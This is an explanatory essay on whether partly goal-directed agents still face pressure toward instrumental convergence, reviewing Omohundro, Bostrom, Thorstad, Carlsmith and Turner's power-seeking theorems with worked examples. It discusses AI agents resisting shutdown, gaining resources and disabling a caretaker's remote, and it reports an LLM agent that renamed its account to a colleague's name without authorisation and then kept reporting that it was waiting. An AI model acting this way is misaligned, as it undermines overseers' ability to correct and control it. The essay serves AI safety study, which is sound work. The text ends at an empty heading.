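# Does partial goal-directedness weaken instrumental convergence?

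## What instrumental convergence claims and what partial goal-directedness means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival, resources and freedom from interference. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. The thesis comes up mostly in debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where it is a leading reason to fear that a machine with a harmless purpose would resist shutdown or gather power over people. Its defenders usually reason about an agent that picks every action for its expected effect on a goal, but few real agents do this. People act from habit, try things out, lose track of what they were doing and want incompatible things at once, and present AI systems mix pursuing tasks with imitating human text. Such agents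 are partly goal-directed, meaning that their behaviour comes only partly from choosing actions for their expected outcomes. The question is whether the thesis applies less strongly to them.

Human behaviour suggests that agents can be only partly goal-directed and still seek power, though usually within limits. This complicates the view, roughly that of *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), that partial goal-directedness clearly weakens instrumental convergence. The paper argues that AI takeover scenarios tend to treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser whose one overriding goal fixes all its other goals, whereas humans have no single utility function (no one scale on which they rank every outcome), and truly intelligent machines would have to be just as flexible. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, describe human behaviour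 as the product of a goal-directed system and a habitual one, and according to *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, a considerable portion of what people do each day is habitual. Yet the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observes that people usually seek resources far beyond their biological needs, often to gain status, friends and influence. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that most people sometimes pursue money, but many fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity.

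The human case is also hard to interpret, because people may like power for its own sake. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the LessWrong forum's wiki, makes a similar point about curiosity: a pure planner would seek information only when it was useful, but evolution gave humans a separate desire for it. If humans also evolved a separate desire for status and control, their ambition is weak evidence about how means-ends reasoning affects an agent that only sometimes uses it.

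### The thesis

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard illustration, in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off, so being off is a very bad outcome by its own standard of value, and it will act to prevent this even if nobody has given it a fear of death. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to that single inference.

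Most later writers use Bostrom's wording of the thesis. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means. Some instrumental goals are convergent, he writes, in that attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug, and he gives tax returns as a counterexample. Hardly anyone has an urge to file one, but people with very different life plans do so every year because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with nearly all those plans.

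The claim concerns most goals and allows exceptions. *Instrumental convergence* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a strategy is convergent if at least 90% of possible goals seem to call for it. The article adds that the strategy must be better than the alternatives for most goals, not just useful. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco gets a traveller there, but someone who can buy the same trip for $400 has no reason to pay that much.

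Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence, the second inferred from the first. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Something can help an agent achieve its goals without the agent being likely to pursue it, and partial goal-directedness is one way for that to happen. Thorstad notes that arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit often assume an agent that optimises for its goals. He sets that problem aside and instead objects that agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. He adds that fears of catastrophe require an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue these things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

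In a 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions that must hold before the thesis predicts that an AI system will seek power in a dangerous way. The system's behaviour in the case at hand must come from planning, whereas a language model might be able to plan but produce its output by some other process. Its later behaviour must be coherent enough to carry the plan out. The plans it considers must include ones for gaining power. It must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. Seeking power must also look better, all things considered, than the best alternative. Carlsmith offers these as conditions for the paradigm case, so an agent that fails one of them may still gain power by another route. Still, the conditions show that the inference can fail at several separate points.

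### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the formal work on power-seeking uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from reward. The basic framework, the Markov decision process, consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probability of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

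Take an office robot in a corridor. It can roll to its dock, where a caretaker switches it off for good, or it can enter the kitchen and from there go on to fetch coffee, tea or water. A reward function assigns a number to each state and serves as the formal stand-in for a final goal: for a coffee robot, 1 for every step at which it holds coffee and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, in each state. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its total is

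r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and an optimal policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. With γ at 0.5 it counts for about a tenth of one per cent, and an agent with that discount factor has little reason to make long preparations.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) instead uses finite decision trees and a utility function over final outcomes, which avoids assuming that everything an agent values can be expressed as a discounted sum. His agents still maximise expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption.

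### Two meanings of "goal-directed"

A Markov decision process does not specify how an agent gets its policy. The agent may work out the consequences of each action or repeat actions that were rewarded in the past, or a programmer may have written the whole policy. This matters because people call behaviour "goal-directed" in two different senses.

In the predictive sense, behaviour is goal-directed if an observer can predict it well by assuming a goal. Bostrom gives "My car really didn't want to start this morning" as an example of attributing a motive without grounds. The car's behaviour is not goal-directed in this sense, because assuming the motive does not help anyone predict what the car will do next. Chess programs do meet the definition. *Instrumental convergence* notes that most humans cannot tell the moves of a modern chess program from those of an ideal player that always picks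 the move most likely to lead to checkmate.

In the causal sense, behaviour is goal-directed if the agent represents outcomes and acts as it does because of them. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour, sets out two criteria from the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson. The agent must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome and that it in some sense wants that outcome. *Hierarchical Action Control* gives a test, by which an action is goal-directed if it changes both when its causal link to the outcome changes and when the outcome's value changes.

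A system can be goal-directed in the predictive sense alone. Suppose a simple machine plays chess endgames from a book that lists, for every position of king and rook against a lone king, a move that leads towards checkmate. An observer who assumes that the machine is trying to give checkmate will predict its moves very well. If the rules changed so that giving checkmate lost the game, the machine would still give checkmate, whereas a program that searches ahead under the new rules would change its play at once. The machine does no planning during play, because whoever compiled the book did it beforehand. Psychologists do much the same with animals and people in the devaluation test, where they make an outcome worthless and check whether the subject stops working for it.

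Neuroscientists draw a related distinction between model-based and model-free control. *Motivational control of habits* describes model-based control as relying on an internal model that relates actions to future states of the environment, and model-free control as retrieving stored action values from memory without using such a model. The program that searches ahead is model-based, while the machine with the book is closer to model-free, though a model-free learner acquires its stored values from its own experience.

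The classic argument for convergence relies on the causal sense. Bostrom expects agents to pursue convergent means because they recognise reasons to, and he thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise them. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and he says he does not care whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. From here on, "partly goal-directed" therefore refers to the causal sense. The predictive sense still matters for safety, because a system can gain power without ever reasoning about it. *Instrumental convergence* sketches a case in which programmers add computing power, the system starts to do better, and reward strengthens whatever behaviour came with the change. The system ends up behaving much as a planner seeking computing power would.

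### Ways of falling short

Agents fall short of full goal-directedness in several ways, which often occur together in one agent.

- Choice can be noisy. A shopper who wants the cheaper of two phone contracts usually picks it, but sometimes picks the dearer one, and more often when the prices are close.
- Habit can take over. A driver who sets out for the shops on a Saturday finds himself on the road to the office. The situation triggers the response because reward strengthened it in the past, whatever the outcome is now worth.
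- An agent may explore. A learning program picks an action at random now and then, and so comes across effects that it had no way of predicting.
- A goal may only adjust a default policy, meaning the behaviour a system falls back on before any goal adjusts it. A language model first learns to imitate human text, and further training then shifts it towards answers that people rate highly.
- The goal may be weak. *Continuous goal representations* gives the case of someone who leaves the desk to fetch a watering can, arrives in the kitchen and wonders why.
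- The goal may be brief. Carlsmith's example is a coding task due in ten minutes: extra computing power would help in principle, but there might be no time to hack into any.
- Goals may conflict. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money and would still not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

### Three measures of pressure

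"Less power-seeking" can mean several things, so it helps to define what would count as weaker instrumental convergence. Power here is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The robot has more power in the kitchen, where it can reach three drinks, than at the dock, where it can only be off. Convergence pressure is how strongly an agent is pushed towards gaining or keeping power, and it can be measured in three ways.

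One measure is the share of goals that favour power. Suppose the robot's reward function is drawn at random, each of the four end states (coffee, tea, water, off) is equally likely to carry the highest reward, and γ is so close to 1 that the extra step through the kitchen has a negligible effect on the discounted reward. Then three in four reward functions favour the kitchen. This measure depends only on the goals and the situation, so it would be the same if no robot existed.

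The share of goals that favour a power-gaining action can differ from the probability that a particular system, with the goals and decision procedure it actually has, takes that action. The two are equal for an ideal agent with an unknown goal, because such an agent always does what its goal favours. Tarsney can therefore define a goal as convergent if an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue it. Partly goal-directed agents don't always do what their goals favour, so the share of goals may be a poor guide to their behaviour. But a lower probability of power-seeking doesn't necessarily make a system safe. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

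The last measure is persistence, meaning whether the system keeps working towards the power by other routes when the direct one is blocked. Omohundro expects systems to be very persistent. He said in the talk that a system with reason to modify itself will "treat any barriers as problems to solve", and that if its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build proxy agents to run the changed code instead.

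A change can lower one of these without affecting the others. Removing tea and water from the kitchen lowers the share of goals that favour going in from three quarters to a half, but a robot whose goal is coffee still goes in as reliably as before and looks for a back door if the front one is locked. If the drinks are put back and the coffee robot chooses at random between dock and kitchen one time in five, its probability of entering falls from 1 to 0.9. The share of goals is still three quarters, and if the randomness affects only that choice, the robot will still go round to the back when the front door is locked. A different robot, which enters the kitchen purely because past reward fixed that response, goes in every time. If the door is locked, though, it may just push at it, because nothing in how it selects actions connects the back door with coffee.

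## Why most goals favour keeping options open

The office robot's figure of three in four came from counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) applies that kind of count to Markov decision processes and proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, at least as many reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. The theorems assume agents that always follow an optimal policy, so they give a baseline for comparison with agents that are noisy, habitual or distracted.

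### Measuring power

Let V*(s) be the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state s. Its average over many reward functions is a measure of how well an agent could do from s if nobody knew its goal. Turner and colleagues make two corrections. They subtract the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it starts, and they rescale the result, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. They call the corrected quantity POWER:

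POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for s, and the average runs over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions.

In their example, an agent can enter a dead end, where it stays forever, or one of two rooms. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If the dead end has reward x, the agent collects x at every step, for a discounted total of x/(1 − γ). Subtracting the initial x leaves γx/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives x. The average of x is 1/2, so the dead end has POWER 1/2.

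The right-hand room contains two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. From the next step on it can sit in whichever state has the higher reward. Its POWER is therefore the average of the larger of two draws, which is 2/3. (The largest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so the office robot's kitchen, which leads to three drinks, has POWER 3/4.)

The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them. If the other has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every second step. POWER there is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. POWER therefore depends on how freely an agent can stay in a state as well as whether it can reach it.

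These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only reward function considered gives 1 in the dead end and 0 elsewhere, the dead end has the highest POWER. To claim that the right-hand room gives more power in general, Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that did not depend on one particular distribution.

### Counting by swapping

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values these three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in one of the six possible orders.

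| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six ways to assign the three values to death, the apple and the cherry make survival optimal. The same result follows from swapping values, without listing all six. If death is best in an assignment, swapping its value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each assignment that favours death thus yields two that favour survival, and no two swaps produce the same assignment. The sizes of the values don't matter, so 10, 9.99 and −1,000 would give the same count.

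The six rows form an orbit, the set of all reward functions produced by rearranging one function's rewards among the states. Repeated values make an orbit smaller. For example, the rewards 10, 0 and 0 can be arranged in only three ways.

"Most reward functions favour action a over action b" means exactly that every orbit has at least as many members for which a is optimal and b is not as members for which b is optimal and a is not. Turner and colleagues state the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is the special case of a distribution that gives it probability 1.

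This definition of "most" is weaker than ordinary usage because it includes an even split. It is also stronger, because the inequality must hold in every orbit, so no choice of values can produce an orbit in which more members favour death than survival. Turner and colleagues left open whether a larger number of suitable swaps would guarantee a more lopsided count, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that it does. If n different swaps each turn a goal that favours death into one that favours survival, and no two of the results coincide, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour survival as favour death. With a thousand alternatives to a single death, at least 1,000 of every 1,001 members with a preference between the two favour survival.

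### From three outcomes to whole environments

In a larger environment the agent chooses among policies, which are whole courses of action. Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. One place offers at least as many options as another if, after some states swap labels, its list of possible visit patterns includes everything on the other's list. Turner and colleagues prove that the place with at least as many options also has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward, whatever the discount factor. Similarly, when the agent chooses between two actions, most reward functions favour the one that leads to more options, provided the agent can reach the states that follow only by taking one of the two actions now.

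Alexander Turner, the lead author, gave an everyday example in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Before a shopping trip, you can ring a friend and either ask for a lift or say you never want to see them again. After the second call, you can still do everything you could have done after the first, except get the lift. Turner called the condition "pretty delicate", because one part of the environment must fit exactly inside the other.

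The condition is easier to meet for agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Rewards collected along the way don't affect that average, so only the states or cycles where the agents could end up need to match. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any given resting place, most reward functions favour these agents ending up somewhere else. A robot might cross the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, but for most reward functions it would not settle there. A robot cannot leave shutdown, however, so most reward functions favour avoiding it altogether if the robot has at least one other place to settle.

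The result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose every game of Pac-Man ends on the same blank "game over" screen. Dying at once and dying on level 53 then lead to the same final state, and Turner told AXRP that agents that care only about average reward need not tend to stay alive. He agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that such agents are then a poor model of what a smart agent would do, and suggested a discount factor slightly below 1. Thorstad changes the division of states in the opposite direction, replacing shutdown with a large network of harmless states that the count then favours.

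### When power is a detour

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), a forum post by Turner under a pen name, shows that the definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. For example, a school-leaver can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. Trade school also leaves open the option of college afterwards, so it gives access to all three careers.

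Trade school therefore has more POWER. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper gives 3/4 for the state with three destinations and 2/3 for the state with two. Yet if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is optimal two times in three, because going to trade school first only delays a college career. In a more extreme example Turner gave for AXRP, someone who can teleport everywhere on Earth except one place would gain power by upgrading the teleporter, but only a person who wants to visit that place has a reason to spend time on the upgrade.

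POWER and the count give different results because POWER depends on how much an agent stands to gain, while the count depends only on which action is better. Choosing college rules out the third career, which is a large loss if that career is best. If a college career is best, choosing trade school only delays it. A school-leaver who already knows which career is best can ignore this difference and take the direct route, but one who will find out only later has a good reason to choose trade school and accept the delay.

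An imperfect agent may have a reason to gain power that a perfect one lacks. In a comment on Alex Turner's post, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that gaining power might be more robust than pursuing a goal directly when the agent's model is inaccurate or circumstances change. Turner wrote in another comment that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. Both remarks are informal, but they count against assuming that every departure from optimality weakens the pressure towards instrumental convergence.

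The result about shutdown still holds despite the detour, which arises because the path through trade school rejoins the path through college. When two actions lead to separate sets of final destinations, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends to have more POWER and to be optimal for an agent that maximises average reward. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common in environments where some actions are irreversible, and permanent shutdown is irreversible.

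### Why the count is not a forecast

The theorems require a finite, fully observable environment with the right symmetries, and an agent that acts optimally. "Most" refers to a count that gives every permutation of a goal the same weight, so the count could not be treated as a probability even if all the other conditions held.

Suppose a developer wants the Pac-Man agent to prefer death and succeeds nine times in ten. The agent will then choose survival 10% of the time, even though four of the six goals in the table favour survival. To get a probability, we have to weight each goal by the chance that the system has it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Tarsney explicitly weights goals equally to model complete ignorance about an agent's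 goals. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about how a given agent will behave from facts about permuted goals.

The theorems also cover probability distributions over goals, but this does not show that a particular developer's distribution favours survival. Suppose exactly one outcome carries a reward, and the developer's method gives a 90% chance that it is death, 5% that it is the cherry and 5% that it is the apple. Permuting the outcomes gives two more distributions, one with 90% on the cherry and one with 90% on the apple. Two of the three favour survival, so the theorems hold, but the developer's own distribution favours death.

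Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes further, arguing that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most agent goals conflict with human ones. The "very probably" needs a premise about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the theorems do not supply one. Turner was more cautious on the AXRP podcast the year before, saying that the paper by itself should not significantly change people's views about real-world AI risk, since it concerned optimal policies and full observability.

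### Which assumptions partly goal-directed agents break

An agent that sometimes chooses at random, like the office robot, violates the assumption that it acts optimally, but its randomness doesn't change how many goals favour keeping options open.

Agents also act suboptimally when they explore, usually because they do not yet know their environment. An appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper gives an example in which an agent faces a fork. The left branch leads to two end states that are easy to find. The right branch leads to three, but two of them require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, the right branch has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will in practice find only one end state on the right, so for that agent the right branch has a value of 1/2 and the left is better. The appendix also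 defines a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. Under this definition, an agent can gain power just by learning. Its POWER at the starting point rises from 1/2 if it acts at random to 3/4 if it knows three of the five end states, and to 5/6 if it knows them all.

A weak goal violates the assumption that one reward function governs every step. The kitchen is valuable because the robot will later pick the best drink there. If the robot is likely to forget its goal on the way, the extra options are worth less.

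A brief goal corresponds to a low discount factor, γ. Many of the theorems allow for a low γ, but the result about shutdown assumes an agent that maximises average reward over an unlimited future. In the robot example, if the dock, the kitchen and the three drinks all have independent uniform rewards, the share of reward functions that favour the kitchen is 1/2 + γ/4. That share falls from nearly three quarters when γ is near 1 to 62.5% when γ is 0.5, and to a half when γ is 0 and only the next step counts.

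The theorems still apply to an agent with conflicting goals if it trades them off at fixed rates, because the goals then add up to one reward function. Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks would appear in that function as large penalties on certain states, and the doubtful assumption would be that such a function is no more likely than its permutations. An agent with no stable way of trading off its goals has no single reward function to permute.

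A default policy breaks the symmetry between outcomes and makes the result depend on the sizes of their values, which made no difference before. Suppose the Pac-Man agent goes left by default, and departing from that default loses it 6 points. The agent now survives only if the better fruit is worth over 6 points more than death. Of the six rows in the table, only the two where death has a value of 0 meet that condition, so the number of rows favouring survival drops from four to two.

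The argument depends on a link between an agent's goals and its actions, and habit breaks that link. Swapping the values of death and the cherry matters only if the agent's choice changes with them. The chess machine that plays from a book makes the same moves however its rewards are permuted. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if its choices change in the required way, and they contrast this with a "stubborn" rule that picks death whatever the values are. Valuing actions for themselves has a similar effect. Turner told AXRP that if an agent's goal is to press certain buttons, whatever the effects, then without further assumptions as many goals favour going left as going right.

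## What noise, satisficing and mixed decision rules change

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency to keep options open survives many departures from optimality, provided that the agent's choices still change when its goal changes. A very noisy agent can meet this condition but an agent with a fixed response cannot, so noise and habit have quite different effects on convergence pressure. The theorems about optimal agents therefore remain relevant to partly goal-directed agents that make some poor choices, as long as their choices still depend on their goals.

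### Retargetable decision procedures

Let f(X | θ) be the probability that an agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its decision procedure has the setting θ. The setting is usually a utility function, but it can be anything permutable. In the Pac-Man example, let A contain death and B contain the cherry and the apple.

The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. For a maximiser, swapping the values of death and the cherry does this. The procedure is n-fold retargetable if n permutations all do this, the permuted settings are ones the agent could have, and no two permutations ever lead to the same setting. Every orbit then has the majority of at least n to one described in the previous section.

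The proof generalises the swapping argument. If m settings in an orbit favour death, each of the n permutations maps them to m different settings that favour survival. These n groups do not overlap, so at least nm settings favour survival.

The count would fail if the groups could overlap. Turner and Tadepalli construct an example in which three settings favour death, and either of two swaps turns each of them into a setting that favours survival. But the swaps produce only three different survival settings in total, so the orbit splits evenly.

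The theorem doesn't require the agent to be rational, or even to have a goal. In one of the paper's toy rules, the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number turns death into survival, so five of the six settings lead to survival.

A broader result in the paper's appendix covers every rule in which the probability of choosing each option depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If death and the cherry swap values, they also swap probabilities of being chosen, because the rule uses no other information about them. An agent is also always at least as likely to pick something from a large set as from a smaller set inside it. These two facts are enough to produce the tendency,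 as long as the surviving options contain n copies of the fatal ones and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged.

The requirement about the menu is strict. Suppose the path to the cherry carries a 10% risk of meeting the ghost. Swapping death and the cherry would turn this gamble into one with a 90% risk of death, which isn't an option in the game, so the theorem no longer applies. A maximiser would still go right for four of the six goals in the table, so the tendency can persist even when the theorem doesn't apply.

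Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training processes, which matters for agents that do not plan. The chess machine that plays from a book is not retargetable, but the process that produced it is, because whoever compiled the book could have compiled one for losing as quickly as possible. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that useful training methods will tend to be retargetable, since a good method can train an agent for many tasks. They acknowledge that their results do not apply to decision-making that isn't retargetable, and that the results are less worrying if the agent is retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes.

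### Four rules with the same average

The appendix applies four decision rules to the Pac-Man choice, with outcome values of 10, 5 and 0. A maximiser picks the best outcome and a minimiser picks the worst. A Boltzmann chooser, like the shopper with the two phone contracts, picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's value and the temperature T sets the amount of noise. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here meaning those worth at least 3.

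The table gives the probability of survival under each rule. Each of the middle columns covers two of the six goals, and the last column averages over all six.

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Minimiser | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | nearly 1 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |

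The minimiser has the same tendency as the maximiser because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, and negating every possible goal gives the same set of goals. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the permuted goals favour survival under each of the four rules, but in their figures for the satisficer, two goals favour survival and four are tied. The theorem still holds because no goal makes the satisficer more likely to die than to survive.

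The averages are equal because a rule that depends only on the outcomes' values treats all three outcomes alike once we average over every way of assigning those values. Each outcome therefore has an average probability of 1/3, and the two in which the agent survives have 2/3 between them. This holds for a Boltzmann chooser at any temperature, from almost perfect maximising to random choice, and for a satisficer at any threshold that at least one outcome meets. With a thousand alternatives to death, the average probability of survival would be 1,000/1,001 for all of these rules.

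Noise in the choice of outcome therefore doesn't weaken the average tendency, but it does change how the probability of survival is spread across goals. As the noise increases, an agent that values a fruit most survives less often, and an agent that values death most survives more often. At a temperature of 10, the agent that values death most survives 49% of the time. Above a temperature of about 10.4, survival is more likely than death for all six goals, compared with four without noise.

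This suggests that the result doesn't depend on agents seeing the point of staying alive. An agent that picks among the three outcomes at random still survives with probability two thirds, because two of the three involve surviving. The model does assume that the agent can reliably reach the outcome it picks, which an agent that chose each action at random could not do.

### Noise in an agent with a safe goal

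Thorstad expects many of his objections to the original theorems to apply to their successors, including this one. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the available acts increases the number of permutations of these values that favour crime, but barely makes this person more likely to commit a crime. Replacing the maximiser with a satisficer doesn't answer this, because the objection is about how likely each goal is, not how the agent chooses.

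For a noisy agent, however, the number of bad options can matter even if its goal is fixed and good, because many individually unlikely options can together be more likely than the one it prefers. Suppose a Boltzmann chooser with a temperature of 1 values shutdown at 10 and every alternative at 0. With one alternative, the agent avoids shutdown about once in 22,000 choices. With 1,000 alternatives, it avoids shutdown 4% of the time, and with a million, 98% of the time.

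This calculation treats every outcome as a separate option. If the million alternatives differ only in trivial ways, a more realistic model would group them and the effect would shrink, as in Thorstad's network of harmless states. The developers could also make shutdown more valuable. If shutdown had a value of 20, the agent would choose one of the million alternatives only 0.2% of the time. But the example shows that noise can increase the pressure on a system whose goal gives it no reason to seek power.

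### Mixing in a fixed response

Many partly goal-directed agents switch between decision rules. Switching makes no difference to the tendency if every rule depends only on expected utilities, because Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency carries over to weighted averages of such rules and to many other combinations. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise has an even chance of survival for four of the six goals and is certain to survive for the other two, so its average chance of survival is again 2/3.

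A fixed response does make a difference. Suppose an agent picks the best outcome with probability p and otherwise follows the "stubborn" rule, which always picks death. It can survive only when it chooses by its goal, so its average probability of survival is

p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p/3.

The theorem about mixtures doesn't apply, because the stubborn rule responds to the label "death" and not to its value.

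The number of goals for which survival is likelier than death changes more abruptly than the average. For each of the four goals that favour survival, the agent survives with probability p. If p is above 1/2, survival is likelier than death for these four goals, as it is for a perfect maximiser. At exactly 1/2, the two outcomes are equally likely for these four, while the other two goals still lead to certain death. Below 1/2, death is likelier for all six. The majority tendency therefore disappears once p is 1/2 or less.

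The two measures can lead to different conclusions. When p is 0.6, survival is more likely than death for four of six goals, but the average probability of survival is only 40%. So even if "most goals" lead a partly goal-directed agent to survive, most agents in a population could still die.

Noise alone did not change the average, but it now affects the point at which the majority tendency disappears. If the goal-based part of the agent is so noisy that it chooses uniformly at random, the agent survives with probability 2p/3 whatever its goal, so survival is more likely than death only if p is above 3/4. A fixed response also limits the effect of having more options. With a thousand alternatives to death, average survival is just under p, and adding more would not raise it above p.

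If the fixed response is to survive, the effect reverses. Average survival becomes 1 − p/3, which rises as the agent becomes less goal-directed, from about 83% when p is 0.5 to about 93% when p is 0.2. At p = 0.2, even an agent that values death most survives 80% of the time.

Both cases follow from one formula. If the fallback leads to survival with probability s, average survival is

p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × s.

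Falling back on a fixed response lowers the average if s is below 2/3 and raises it if s is above that. A robot that returns to its dock whenever it loses track of its task has an s of 0, while one that continues what it was doing may have an s near 1. With n alternatives to death, the threshold is n/(n + 1), which is very close to 1 when n is large. So when there are many alternatives, nearly any fallback that sometimes allows shutdown will lower the average, though by very little if it seldom does so.

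These formulas describe a single choice and leave out persistence, which a fixed response lacks.

### One planned step or fifty

Over a sequence of choices, the effect of partial planning depends on what the agent has to do to gain power. The following illustration uses invented numbers. An office robot passes a switch that permanently disables the caretaker's remote control. Its goal favours flipping the switch, but it plans on only 10% of its passes and otherwise rolls by. If the passes are independent, the probability that it has flipped the switch after 50 of them is

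1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

Another robot plans 90% of the time. To gain control of the building's power supply, it must take 50 planned steps in a row, and a single unplanned step ruins the attempt. Its probability of success is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

The robot that nearly always plans almost certainly fails, while the one that hardly ever plans almost certainly gains its advantage. A lapse only delays that robot, because the switch is still there on the next pass and a single success is permanent.

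It matters a great deal whether the remote control stays disabled permanently. If the caretaker switched it back on before 10% of the robot's passes, it would be disabled only about half the time in the long run. If the robot's own unplanned behaviour switched it back on during 90% of passes, it would be disabled 10% of the time.

Shutdown reverses the first example, because one unplanned step can cause a permanent loss. An agent that passes 50 points where an unplanned step would lead to permanent shutdown must plan at all of them to survive. If it plans 90% of the time, its probability of surviving is 0.005. But if its unplanned steps are harmless, it may survive for a long time without planning. Lapses can therefore make an agent bad at protecting itself but still able to gain lasting advantages that take one step.

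*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. An AI agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account to the colleague's name, though this gave it no evident power. Then it sent its question to the wrong person and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent never finished the job, but its unauthorised change to the account was still in place when the run ended.

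Both figures in the illustration hold only if lapses are independent. If each robot instead plans either all day or not at all, and all 50 passes or steps fall on the same day, the first robot flips the switch with probability 0.1 and the second completes its plan with probability 0.9. This reverses the order of the two results, although the planning rates are unchanged. For long tasks, how an agent's lapses cluster may matter as much as how many there are.

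### How failure rates change with length

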